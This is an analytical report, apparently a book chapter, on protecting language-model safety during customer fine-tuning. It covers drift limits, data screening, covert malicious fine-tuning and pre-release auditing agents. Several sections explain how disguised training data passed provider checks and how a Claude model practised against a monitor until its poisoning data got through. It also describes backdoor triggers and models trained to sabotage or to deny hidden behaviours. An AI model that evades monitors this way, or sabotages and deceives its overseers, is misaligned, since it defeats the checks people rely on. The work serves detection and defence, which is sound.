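Measuring drift only on harmful prompts should interfere less with an unrelated task. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states the goal as a limit on drift instead of a penalty. Training should minimise the task loss while keeping the model's response to every harmful prompt within a small distance ε of the original response. The paper's method, GuardSpace, first runs a sample of harmful prompts through the base model and records the inputs X that reach each layer. It then inserts a matrix P into the adapter, so that the adapter adds BAP to the layer's weights instead of BA. It chooses P so that PX = 0. BAPX is then zero whatever values B and A take during training, so the adapter's updates have no effect on the sampled prompts.

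On Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned for school mathematics, GuardSpace gave a harmful score of 3.6% and a task accuracy of 28.0%. AsFT, an earlier protective method, gave a harmful score of 14.4% and an accuracy of 26.0%. GuardSpace did better on both measures, but this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy GuardSpace loses relative to unprotected training. Its mathematical guarantee covers the sampled prompts. Its protection against a new harmful request depends on how similarly the model internally processes that request and the sampled prompts.

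### Accidents and adversaries

Most customers who damage a model's safety behaviour will do so by accident. Providers would like the same safeguards to prevent deliberate damage too, but the evidence suggests they do so only partly.

Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) built *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit for comparing safeguards under the same conditions, because researchers had been testing each one on different data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven tasks, including news classification, mathematics and summarising conversations. For each task, they used a harmless dataset, one with 5% openly harmful examples and one with 30%. They compared ordinary adapter training with two safeguards, Vaccine and Lisa. Vaccine makes the model more resistant to disturbance before the customer's training begins. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's examples and on safety examples, and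 limits how far the weights drift.

The main measure was the share of harmful requests that a model answered without a standard refusal phrase. This is crude because it also counts muddled answers with no useful content as failures. After training on harmless data, ordinary training and Vaccine gave rates between 12% and 25%, depending on the task, while Lisa's rate was higher, reaching 39%. With 30% harmful data, Lisa had the lowest rate. On Alpaca, for example, its rate was 18.6%, compared with 38.5% for each of the other two.

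In the earlier example of a month with 1,000 harmless jobs and 10 harmful ones, a provider that used Lisa on every job could weaken refusals in many models trained on harmless data to limit the damage in the 10 trained on harmful data. Hossain and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability with Lisa. Scores on a broad knowledge test were about 46% with both Lisa and ordinary training, but such a test does not measure whether a model has learned the customer's task.

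Kaczér and colleagues' selected examples almost eliminated misaligned answers to general questions, but the model trained on harmful medical advice still gave harmful answers to 52% of medical questions, the same as without any safeguard. They consider this an advantage, because a safeguard that preserves narrow learning also lets legitimate customers train models for unusual tasks. However, it would not have stopped someone who wanted a model that gave bad medical advice. The drift penalty reduced the figure to 36%, but it also prevented the model from learning the new arithmetic, because it penalises large changes in behaviour whether or not they are harmful.

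Adding good examples can also hide a problem instead of removing it. In experiments on conditional misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when most of the data was insecure code. When the questions resembled the training data in form, the rate rose above 20% for several of the mixtures. Training a model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations worked better, bringing the rate on such questions down to about 0.4%, compared with zero for the untuned model. The models trained on mixed data passed the standard test even though nobody had tried to hide their misalignment, which was an accident of how they generalised.

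A penalty on safety prompts protects the behaviour that those prompts exercise, and the provider has to choose the prompts in advance. A broad sample has a fair chance of catching accidental damage, which has no target, but an adversary could deliberately target behaviour that the sample leaves out.

Further training can also undo the protection a drift penalty gives. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained under such a penalty became broadly misaligned after a small amount of further training without one. On a hosted service, the provider can apply the penalty to every job, including those that start from an already tuned model, but it would have to measure drift from the original base model each time. If it measured from the latest tuned version, each job could stay within the limit while successive jobs moved the model further from the behaviour the provider had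 tested.

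## Screening training data, and the limits that covert training exposes

A provider can check a customer's file and refuse it before training starts. Microsoft's scan of the clinic's 300 letters was a check of this kind. Such a check can stop an openly harmful job, but it covers only the submitted text, not that text's effect on the model. Someone with a harmful purpose could therefore try to submit text that passes the check but makes the model harmful.

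### From a score to a rejected job

A data gate relies on a classifier, a model that estimates how strongly a piece of text belongs to each of several categories of harm. Microsoft bases its fine-tuning checks partly on the content filtering that it also applies to requests and answers. This filtering grades text in each of the scan's four categories as safe, low, medium or high. The grade depends on context as well as subject. Microsoft grades medical material about self-harm as safe, a personal account of struggling with such thoughts as low, and text that promotes self-harm as medium or high.

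With a threshold of medium, the gate flags anything graded medium or high. Suppose one of the clinic's letters says that a patient has no thoughts of self-harm, which is safe by Microsoft's definitions. The letter would still pass if the classifier mistakenly graded it low, but the gate would flag it if the classifier graded it medium. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages and warns that accuracy and false positive rates may vary in others, so a clinic that writes in Polish has less assurance than one that writes in German.

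Microsoft's description of the fine-tuning check doesn't include the severity level at which a job fails. A customer's own content filter settings don't affect the check.

The provider also has to decide how many flagged examples a file may contain. The simplest kind of gate uses pointwise screening, which judges each training example on its own. It can be written as a rule:

reject the job if (number of examples with s(xᵢ) > t) / n > k

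Here n is the number of examples in the file, s(xᵢ) is the classifier's score for example i, t is the threshold for a single example and k is the share of flagged examples that the provider tolerates. If k is zero, one flag rejects the job, so a 2% error rate stops nearly every harmless file of 300 letters, as calculated earlier. If k is 5%, the gate rejects the file only when it flags more than 15 letters, which would happen by chance to fewer than one harmless file in a thousand. But a file with 15 harmful examples could also pass.

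That calculation assumes the classifier's errors are independent, and often they won't be. A classifier that misclassifies one psychiatric letter will probably misclassify others like it. A psychiatric clinic might therefore have every job rejected while a dental clinic has none rejected, even if the average error rate across all customers is low.

Accuracy also varies between categories. OpenAI's Moderation API, a free classifier for developers, returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the classifier's test results at its release in September 2024, using a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier would score 1. The classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but only 0.673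 for instructions on self-harm and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of the gap may come from the test data, since rare categories tend to score lower on this measure.

OpenAI has screened training data with more than this classifier. When it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it announced that training data would go through the Moderation API and a separate moderation system powered by GPT-4. Its current guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists the categories in which OpenAI tests a finished model but doesn't explain how OpenAI judges the training file. Developers quote a rejection message that gives two possible reasons: the file has too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or it attempts to create outputs that violate them. "Too many" suggests a count, as in the rule above. Judging what a file attempts to create may involve looking at the examples together.

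According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company scans each image before training and leaves out any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from automated programs. The job continues without them, and the customer can see why OpenAI skipped each one.

### Unexplained rejections

Developers have complained on OpenAI's and Microsoft's forums about rejections they couldn't explain. These anecdotes give an idea of who runs into trouble and what happens next. They don't establish a false positive rate, because other readers can't inspect the files and customers whose jobs went through had little reason to post.

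Some of these developers needed data about harmful or contentious subjects. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic researcher wanted to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, using examples that included political debate and some crude language. OpenAI rejected the file, although the researcher had earlier run the same task on GPT-3.5. Support staff suggested removing the problematic examples, but the researcher replied that this would make the results impossible to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI also rejected a public collection of tweets that is widely used for research.

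Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Microsoft had flagged 70 items for violence in training data for a classifier, although the project needed them. Ayala's organisation already had Microsoft's approval to modify its content filters, but this did not cover the training check. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported having a job rejected for violence when its data included dialogue from films and television.

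Other developers couldn't find anything to fix. One contributor to the thread about political discourse ran about 900 examples through the Moderation API and removed the 17 it flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the file. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a developer removed every example with a flag in any category, which left 6% of the data, and OpenAI rejected that too. Another developer asked, in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, whether OpenAI applied a hidden threshold to the file's cumulative risk.

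OpenAI's 2023 announcement suggests a simpler explanation: a file can pass the Moderation API and then fail OpenAI's other moderation system. But OpenAI's support staff had recommended using the Moderation API to find the problem. If the two systems disagree, a customer who follows this advice may discard good data and still be unable to run the fine-tuning job.

The same data could also get different results. *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* describes two nearly identical jobs that a developer ran at the same time on the same data; one finished, and OpenAI blocked the other. In March 2025, a Microsoft customer found that images accepted a month earlier now failed because the system classified most of them as CAPTCHAs. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, support guessed that OpenAI had made its detection stricter. The rule against CAPTCHAs is public,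 but knowing it didn't help the customer because the classifier applying it had apparently changed.

Some of these errors may come from deliberate caution. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* explains that the company accepts some false positives when it checks text from the Playground, a site where developers try out models, to reduce the risk of missing harmful content. OpenAI may make a similar choice for training data, where a false positive is more disruptive to the customer because rejecting a file can stop a project rather than affect one answer.

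### What to tell a rejected customer

Providers have a reason to keep some of their screening criteria secret. If a provider published its classifier and thresholds, a hostile customer could revise a file privately until it passed and then submit it once. If the customer must test each version on the provider's service, every failed attempt leaves a record that the provider can investigate. Explaining rejections in detail weakens this protection, since the customer can use a list of flagged lines to work out what to change.

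However, most customers stopped by a gate may be honest. In the earlier example of 1,010 jobs, 20 of the 28 flagged jobs were harmless. An honest customer who doesn't know which lines caused the rejection can only guess, and some developers described splitting their files and submitting the pieces to find the fault. If the clinic could see that the gate had flagged a routine sentence about a patient's mood, it could also help the provider by reporting the mistake, which the provider could then correct for every other clinic.

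Keeping the details of the check secret also gives limited protection. The provider can withhold its reasons, but customers still learn whether they passed, because an approved customer gets a model. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails its data check, so repeated attempts are cheap unless it limits them another way. A hidden threshold mainly hinders someone who trims an openly harmful file until it just passes, because a file made to look harmless may never come near the threshold.

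A reasonable compromise would be to tell customers which categories and lines caused a rejection, keep the classifier and exact thresholds private, and limit how often a customer can resubmit. The limit would be a small burden on honest customers, because someone who knows which lines to fix needs few attempts. Customers such as Ayala, whose work requires violent text, would also need a way to get human review of the file. Microsoft already names the categories, and the error message that Ayala quoted included a count and a place for line numbers. The OpenAI message that developers quote includes neither categories nor line numbers.

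### Judging a file as a whole

Even an accurate pointwise screen can't distinguish between two files with the same scores, because under the rule given earlier the decision depends only on the examples' individual scores. The files' effects on a model can still differ, as they did in the experiments on insecure code.

To judge a file as a whole, a provider would have to work out what its examples have in common and what a particular base model is likely to learn from them. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether AI systems could do this before training. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each combination, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the misbehaviour significantly more common. The researchers compare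 this estimate with what happened when they trained the model, which they measured with 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour.

A forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case in which the misbehaviour increased than to one in which it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they simply read a sample of the data and answered.

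A system that broke the task into parts scored 0.80. An AI model first searches the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A separate step uses the report to score how coherently the data pushes a model towards each kind of misbehaviour. A statistical formula then combines four numbers: that score, the highest score for any misbehaviour, how often the misbehaviour had emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, and how often the untuned model already shows it. The formula relied mostly on the highest score, which measures how strongly the data pushes the model towards misbehaviour of any kind.

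When half the test cases were harmful, the system classified 69.7% correctly, which is well above chance but too weak for automatic rejection. If it erred equally often on harmful and harmless cases, then in the month with 1,000 harmless and 10 harmful jobs it would flag about 7 harmful jobs and about 300 harmless ones. A provider could use such a forecast to choose jobs for closer testing, but would have less reason to rely on it against a determined adversary, because Chen and colleagues list deliberately obfuscated datasets among the cases that still need testing.

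They also used the system's findings to help a classifier remove examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The 1,000 examples they used had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. On the multiple-choice questions, misalignment increased less in four models when they were trained on the edited data than when they were trained on the original. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the difference was too small to establish a benefit.

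Part of the difficulty may be that a harmful trait doesn't always come from a few bad examples that a filter can remove. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that filtering often works surprisingly poorly even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Engels and Nanda studied traits that a version of Gemini had acquired through supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about dates. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the sample answers with answers from a different model removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. They attribute the trait largely to the model that wrote the original answers.

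### Covert malicious fine-tuning

Covert malicious fine-tuning is deliberately training a model to behave harmfully, using data made to look harmless to the provider's checks. Several other problems also lead a model to give harmful answers, but they lack the harmful aim, the disguise, or both.

| Problem | Example | Who intends the harm? | Does the training data look harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
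| Covert malicious fine-tuning | A customer wants a model that assists with fraud and disguises the training file | The customer | No, by design |
| Openly harmful training | A customer wants the same model and makes no attempt to disguise the file | The customer | Yes |
| Accidental damage | A clinic trains a model on its letters, and the model refuses fewer harmful requests | Nobody | No |
| Poisoning by a third party | A company collects examples from the public, and one contributor plants harmful ones | The contributor | It may or may not |
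| A prompt that defeats safeguards | A user words a request so that an unchanged model answers when it should refuse | The user | There is no training data |

Covert training and accidental damage can look the same when a provider screens training data, since both start with a file that seems harmless. The provider should still respond to them differently. A customer who has weakened a model by accident needs a warning and perhaps a safer training method, while a customer who did it on purpose may lose access altogether. The file alone may not be enough evidence to tell which happened.

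When a third party poisons the training data, the customer is a victim and has its own reasons to look for bad data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines poisoning as a way to extract a company's proprietary data and tests filters that the company could apply to contributions before training. Screening training data does not stop harmful prompts, which the provider has to catch with the model's own refusals or with filters on requests and answers.

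In 2024, Halawi and colleagues tested covert training on GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), they defeated data screening, safety examples added to the training, tests of the tuned model and filters on its answers. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) used harmless-looking data to bypass the detection systems on OpenAI's fine-tuning API. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had one of Anthropic's Claude models write training data that made a small research model misaligned but passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses.

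The test on GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced the model and many of the systems around it. Anthropic's test is recent, but it deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor, and Claude succeeded after enough attempts. This supports keeping a classifier private and limiting resubmissions. Balcells Obeso and colleagues point out that the monitor is one of several defences and that nobody deployed the resulting models. Still, a language model disguised the data, so this kind of attack may come to require less human skill.

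### What a pass is worth

Whether passing the screen means that a file is probably harmless to train on depends on how harmful files compare with harmless ones.

About 1% of the 1,010 jobs in the earlier month were harmful. Of the 982 that passed the check, 2 were harmful, or about 0.2%. For that mix of jobs, passing the check was good evidence that a job was harmless.

Suppose all 10 harmful customers disguise their data so well that the check flags it at the same 2% rate as harmless data. On average, 9.8 of the 10 harmful jobs pass, along with 980 harmless ones. Harmful jobs make up about 1% of those that pass, the same share as before the check, so a pass gives the provider no information about whether a job is harmful. Real disguises may work less well, but the provider can't measure its detection rate on disguised files using only the ones it has caught.

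Screening is still useful, although this limits what a provider can conclude from it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that layered checks can detect openly harmful data. Without such checks, misuse can be very cheap. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) put the cost of compromising GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through fine-tuning in 2023 at less than $0.20. When screening works, an attacker has to spend time disguising the data, and a failed attempt may alert the provider. Screening also protects honest customers who have overlooked harmful material in a large file.

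The three attack results also do not show that covert malicious fine-tuning is common, or whether anyone has used it outside research, because they come from researchers testing defences rather than from investigations of customers. Public reports would be a poor guide to its frequency, because a successful job would look ordinary to the provider.

A provider that records its checks should therefore log a pass as "no openly harmful content found" rather than "safe". To learn more, it has to examine the tuned model as well as the training file. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes doing this before deployment, without disrupting legitimate customers.

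## Testing and auditing a tuned model before release

Microsoft and OpenAI both test a tuned model before the customer can use it. Microsoft uses the simulated conversations described earlier, which cover four categories of harm and follow the same approach as its tests of base models. OpenAI's tests cover 13 categories, including threatening harassment, instructions for illegal acts, propaganda and advice that violates its policies. OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each category and blocks the model if too many answers fail in any one.

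Both companies tell the customer which categories failed, so OpenAI's customers get a clearer explanation when a model fails than when a training file fails. These tests are easy to repeat on every job and can detect much of the accidental damage that ordinary datasets cause.

A model close to a threshold can pass or fail by luck. Suppose a test blocks a model if more than 5 of its 100 answers are harmful, and a tuned model gives harmful answers 5% of the time. That model has about a 62% chance of passing. A customer who trained three such models would have a 94% chance of getting at least one through. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run if the model fails. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used 150 checkpoints to study how repeatable such measurements are. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that data and settings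 that had once passed OpenAI's test later failed it.

### Conditions missing from the test

A fixed test measures a model's behaviour only on the inputs it contains. Testing therefore finds a backdoor only if some test input contains the trigger, the feature of a prompt that sets off the hidden behaviour (Bulut, 2026, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*).

A larger test helps less than one might expect. If a fraction q of all inputs meet the condition and the test draws n inputs at random, the chance that at least one of them meets it is

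1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1 in 10,000 and n at 330, the chance is about 3%. Even if that happened, the model would probably pass, because a single harmful answer is unlikely to exceed the threshold. An adversary can also make q practically zero by choosing a condition that ordinary users would never meet.

Such conditions can also arise by accident. In the experiments on insecure code, models trained on mixed data passed the standard questions but gave misaligned answers to questions that resembled their training data. The training file is therefore a good place to look for conditions to test. Providers have that file, but they make no use of it if they run the same test for every customer.

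### An agent that investigates the job

An auditing agent is an AI model with tools for investigating another model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents developed to look for hidden faults. Human experts had done this job before, but an expert who knows the answer can't repeat the exercise. Researchers can start many copies of an agent from the same point and measure how often they succeed.

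In October 2025, Egler, Schulman and Carlini applied the idea to fine-tuning services in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their agent has access to the training data, the base model and the tuned model, and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 means the tuned model behaved safely throughout, 5 or 6 means it gave concerning answers in particular contexts, and 9 or 10 means it had severe and systematic failures. The provider chooses the score at which it flags a job.

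The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, given instructions but no extra training. It could open training examples one at a time, or have a smaller model scan the whole file in blocks of 100 and flag anything suspicious. It could send the same message to both models and compare their answers. It could also run the benchmark of 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used, either unchanged or adapted to a format suggested by the training data. Finally, it could write and run short programs. The agent chose which tools to use and in what order, and stopped when it had enough evidence for a score.

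The adapted benchmark addresses the weakness of fixed tests. Several of the harmful models looked fairly safe on the standard requests and gave harmful answers only when the requests took a particular form. An agent that has read the file can guess that form and test the guess. The base model serves as a control, because if both models give the same bad answer, the customer's training didn't cause it.

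### Thirteen tuned models

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that they had tuned through OpenAI's API. Eight reproduced published attacks, including covert malicious fine-tuning, backdoors and subliminal learning, and the researchers confirmed that each attack worked. The other five were tuned on harmless data: two collections of general instructions and answers, a dataset on proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and the educational version of the insecure-code data.

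OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged nothing in most of the eight harmful files, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, one of the two harmless general datasets. A check that counted these flags would have rejected HelpSteer before most of the harmful files.

With each set of tools, the researchers audited each model 20 separate times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent flagged the model in 56.2% of the audits of harmful models and 1% of the audits of harmless ones. It caught every attack in at least some audits, but it struggled most with subliminal learning, where the training data offered few clues. Because 56.2% is an average over eight attacks, an adversary who knew which attack the agent missed most often could choose it and be detected less often.

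The table shows the detection rate for each set of tools at three false positive rates.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Querying both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading and querying | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Reading, querying and fixed benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
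| Reading, querying and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Reading, querying and file summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Reading, querying, adapted benchmark and file summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these plus running programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Querying the models was almost useless by itself, since an agent that hasn't seen the training data has no basis for choosing its questions. Reading training examples was the best single tool at all three false positive rates. The file summary helped the agent find harmful material that it would probably have missed if it had only opened a few examples.

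The second-to-last row looks odd because adding the file summary to the adapted benchmark cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate, and letting the agent run programs then raised it to 56.2%. At a 5% rate, the two largest sets of tools did almost equally well, at 59.5% and 60.1%. The most likely explanation is that a few harmless audits received the highest scores, which can change the 1% results a lot. With 100 harmless audits, a 1% limit allows only one false alarm, and because the scale stops at 10, any threshold that excludes a harmless audit scoring 10 also excludes every harmful one.

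Over all possible thresholds, the best combination of tools was reading, querying and the adapted benchmark. With those three, audits of harmful models outscored audits of harmless ones 86.5% of the time (counting a tie as half), compared with 81.1% for the full set. A provider that chose its tools by the 56.2% figure might choose a worse pre-release check.

### How firm the 1% is

The false positive rate is less well supported than the detection rate. It comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models. Auditing one model 20 times shows how consistently the agent judges that model, but little about how it would judge other customers' jobs. If one in six legitimate jobs belonged to a type that the agent always flagged, a random sample of five would include none of that type 40% of the time. The researchers also chose the threshold of 9 to give a 1% false positive rate on these same audits,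 so the rate could well be higher on new harmless jobs.

"Harmless" here describes the purpose of the training, and the resulting model may still be less safe. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were neither very helpful nor coherent. One of the general collections was Alpaca, which had weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The study counts a high score as a false positive even when the agent has correctly found such damage, because the customer intended no harm. The agent also made plain mistakes, often rating the protein model as risky because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

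A provider could reduce this confusion by asking for two scores, one for how unsafe the tuned model is and one for how strongly the evidence points to a harmful purpose. The first score would still need careful interpretation, because a skilled agent can sometimes get a harmful answer from an ordinary model.

### Pooling ten audits

A single audit can go wrong if the agent fixates on an odd example or never tries the right question. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits of the same job and gave the assessments to another copy of the agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving a final score. Every agent had only two tools, one for reading examples and one for querying the models.

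The pooled audits detected 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for single audits with the same tools. At a 5% false positive rate the gap was much smaller, with pooled audits detecting 55.8% and single audits 40.4%. So pooling helped mainly by removing stray high scores from harmless jobs. It can't correct a mistake that all ten audits share, such as the same misreading of a dataset.

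A single audit with these two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. A pooled audit would cost somewhat more than $10, which a provider could afford on most jobs of around $120 but not on a job that costs a few dollars.

Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 had a detection rate of 16.6% in single audits, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, gave harmless jobs suitably low scores but couldn't elicit the harmful behaviour. The researchers did not use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. A provider that uses a safety-trained model as an auditor may have to relax the model's safeguards for audits.

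The agent reads text that the customer wrote, so the customer could influence it. The researchers tried to distract the agent with misleading training data and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated adversary might succeed.

### One right alarm in 19

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, a much smaller share than in the earlier example of 1,010 jobs. If the agent performs as it did with all its tools, it catches 56.2% of the 10 malicious jobs, or about 6, and misses about 4. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100, so roughly one flagged job in 19 is malicious.

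In general, if p is the share of jobs that are malicious, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate,

share of alarms that are right = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Here p is 0.001, D is 0.562 and F is 0.01, so the share is 5.3%. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious instead of 10, the share would rise to 36% with the same agent. The provider doesn't know p and can't work it out from the number of alarms unless it knows F accurately.

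Improving the detection rate would barely help, because an agent that caught all 10 malicious jobs would still be right in only one alarm out of 11. For half the alarms to be right at the current detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,800, and a provider would need to audit many thousands of different harmless jobs to confirm a rate that low. Auditing 100 harmless jobs without a false alarm would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 300 false alarms in this example.

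A provider therefore shouldn't reject a customer on one of these alarms. It can hold the model back and look again.

### A second review

Suppose a person reviews all of the roughly 106 flagged jobs, upholding 90% of the correct flags and dismissing 95% of the false ones. About 5 malicious jobs and 5 harmless ones remain flagged, so about half of the confirmed flags are correct. The owners of all the flagged jobs have to wait during the review.

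The provider could instead run the agent again and act only if both audits flag the job. How well this works depends on whether the two audits make the same mistakes.

| Procedure | Malicious jobs caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.6 | 99.9 | 5% |
| Two audits with independent errors | 3.2 | 1.0 | 76% |
| Two audits with identical errors | 5.6 | 99.9 | 5% |
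| One audit, then a human reviewer | 5.1 | 5.0 | 50% |

If the audits are independent, the formula applies with D² and F² in place of D and F. This removes almost all of the false alarms, but also nearly half of the correct ones. Real repeat audits would fall between the two cases. An agent that misreads a protein dataset once is likely to misread it again, so a reviewer with different information, such as an account of the customer's business, would add more than another run of the same agent. None of these procedures can recover the 4 or so malicious jobs that the first audit missed, because nobody reviews those jobs again. To find any of them, the provider would have to review a sample of the jobs that passed.

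An experiment at Anthropic gives some evidence on how people and agents work together on audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. An agent then produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly.

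The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its assessments of individual transcripts were nearly always right, but the evidence disappeared when the system averaged over thousands of them, partly because all five models behaved erratically. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A second reviewer of a fine-tuning job should also start from the worst transcripts, because averages can hide behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. The experiment involved only one expert and five models, and a customer trying to avoid detection would leave less obvious evidence.

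### Audits that only query the model

Some auditors can't see the training data. A company that buys a tuned model from a contractor may only be able to send requests to the model, and a provider that has promised confidentiality may prefer not to open its customers' files. Several studies from 2026 tested what such auditors can find.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, looked for poisoning that makes a model insert particular content whenever it performs one kind of task. Their method compares the tuned model with its base model in two steps. It first gives both models the same text from 141 candidate tasks and measures how far their probabilities for the next token, P and Q, differ. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is built from the KL divergence used in drift penalties:

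JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The three tasks with the largest average difference go on to the second step. For each task, the method collects 90 answers from each model and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's.

The researchers tested the method on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. It detected the poisoning and named the right task for 56 of them. The poisoning was effective in only 53 of the 108, which gave the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, and the method got 45 of those right. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, whose dialogue summaries kept repeating the phrase "make sure". In further tests, it wrongly flagged clean models because of words that legitimate training had introduced. A clinic that trained its model to use a standard closing line could trigger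 the same kind of false alarm.

Checking more tasks made the results worse. When the second step covered all 141, the method flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones, because each extra task was another chance for a harmless phrase to recur. But the list of candidates has to include the right task. Without it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Fixed tests have the same weakness, although the 141 tasks cover much more than a few categories of harm.

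A hidden behaviour can also leave traces on inputs that don't trigger it. Bulut compared a code-writing model with backdoored versions of it on six ordinary programming tasks and listed the tokens that training had made more probable. A language model that read these lists, along with a description of what the training was meant to change, flagged 46 of 47 backdoored versions without knowing the trigger. It flagged 40 of the 47 from a summary of the changes to the weights. The base model had only 270 million parameters, and Bulut didn't test the method against an adversary who knew about it.

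An auditor without the base model has less information. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each answer back to the model as the next request, so that the conversation drifted towards the model's training data. They started such chains from 20 ordinary prompts on each of six backdoored models and found the backdoor in five. A single chain succeeded only 19.2% of the time, and there were two false positives. If the chains had succeeded independently at that rate, all 20 would have missed a model only about 1.4% of the time. All 20 missed the sixth model, however, so repeating a test doesn't help much with a model on which that kind of test fails.

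*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model can describe behavioural differences between two models from their answers alone, about as accurately as a method that analyses the answers with an interpretability tool. The paper also notes that comparing models through an API can reveal only differences that show up in their outputs, and that people still have to verify the important ones.

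### Newer tests of auditing agents

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test for auditing agents. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, resistance to AI regulation or a secret loyalty, and to deny it when asked. The agent had up to ten guesses about each model, and an audit succeeded if any was right.

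The agent succeeded in about 37% of audits using ordinary conversation alone, which is about the access that most model APIs provide. The best tools raised this above 50%, also by only querying the model. In these tools, a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results. One audited model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent discovered this when the tool generated messages from users who mentioned working at Anthropic.

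These rates aren't comparable with the 56.2% from the fine-tuning study. The agent in AuditBench had no training data to read, but it did have the information that every model had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure false positives. An agent that always makes ten guesses can score well on it and still be useless for deciding which models to release.

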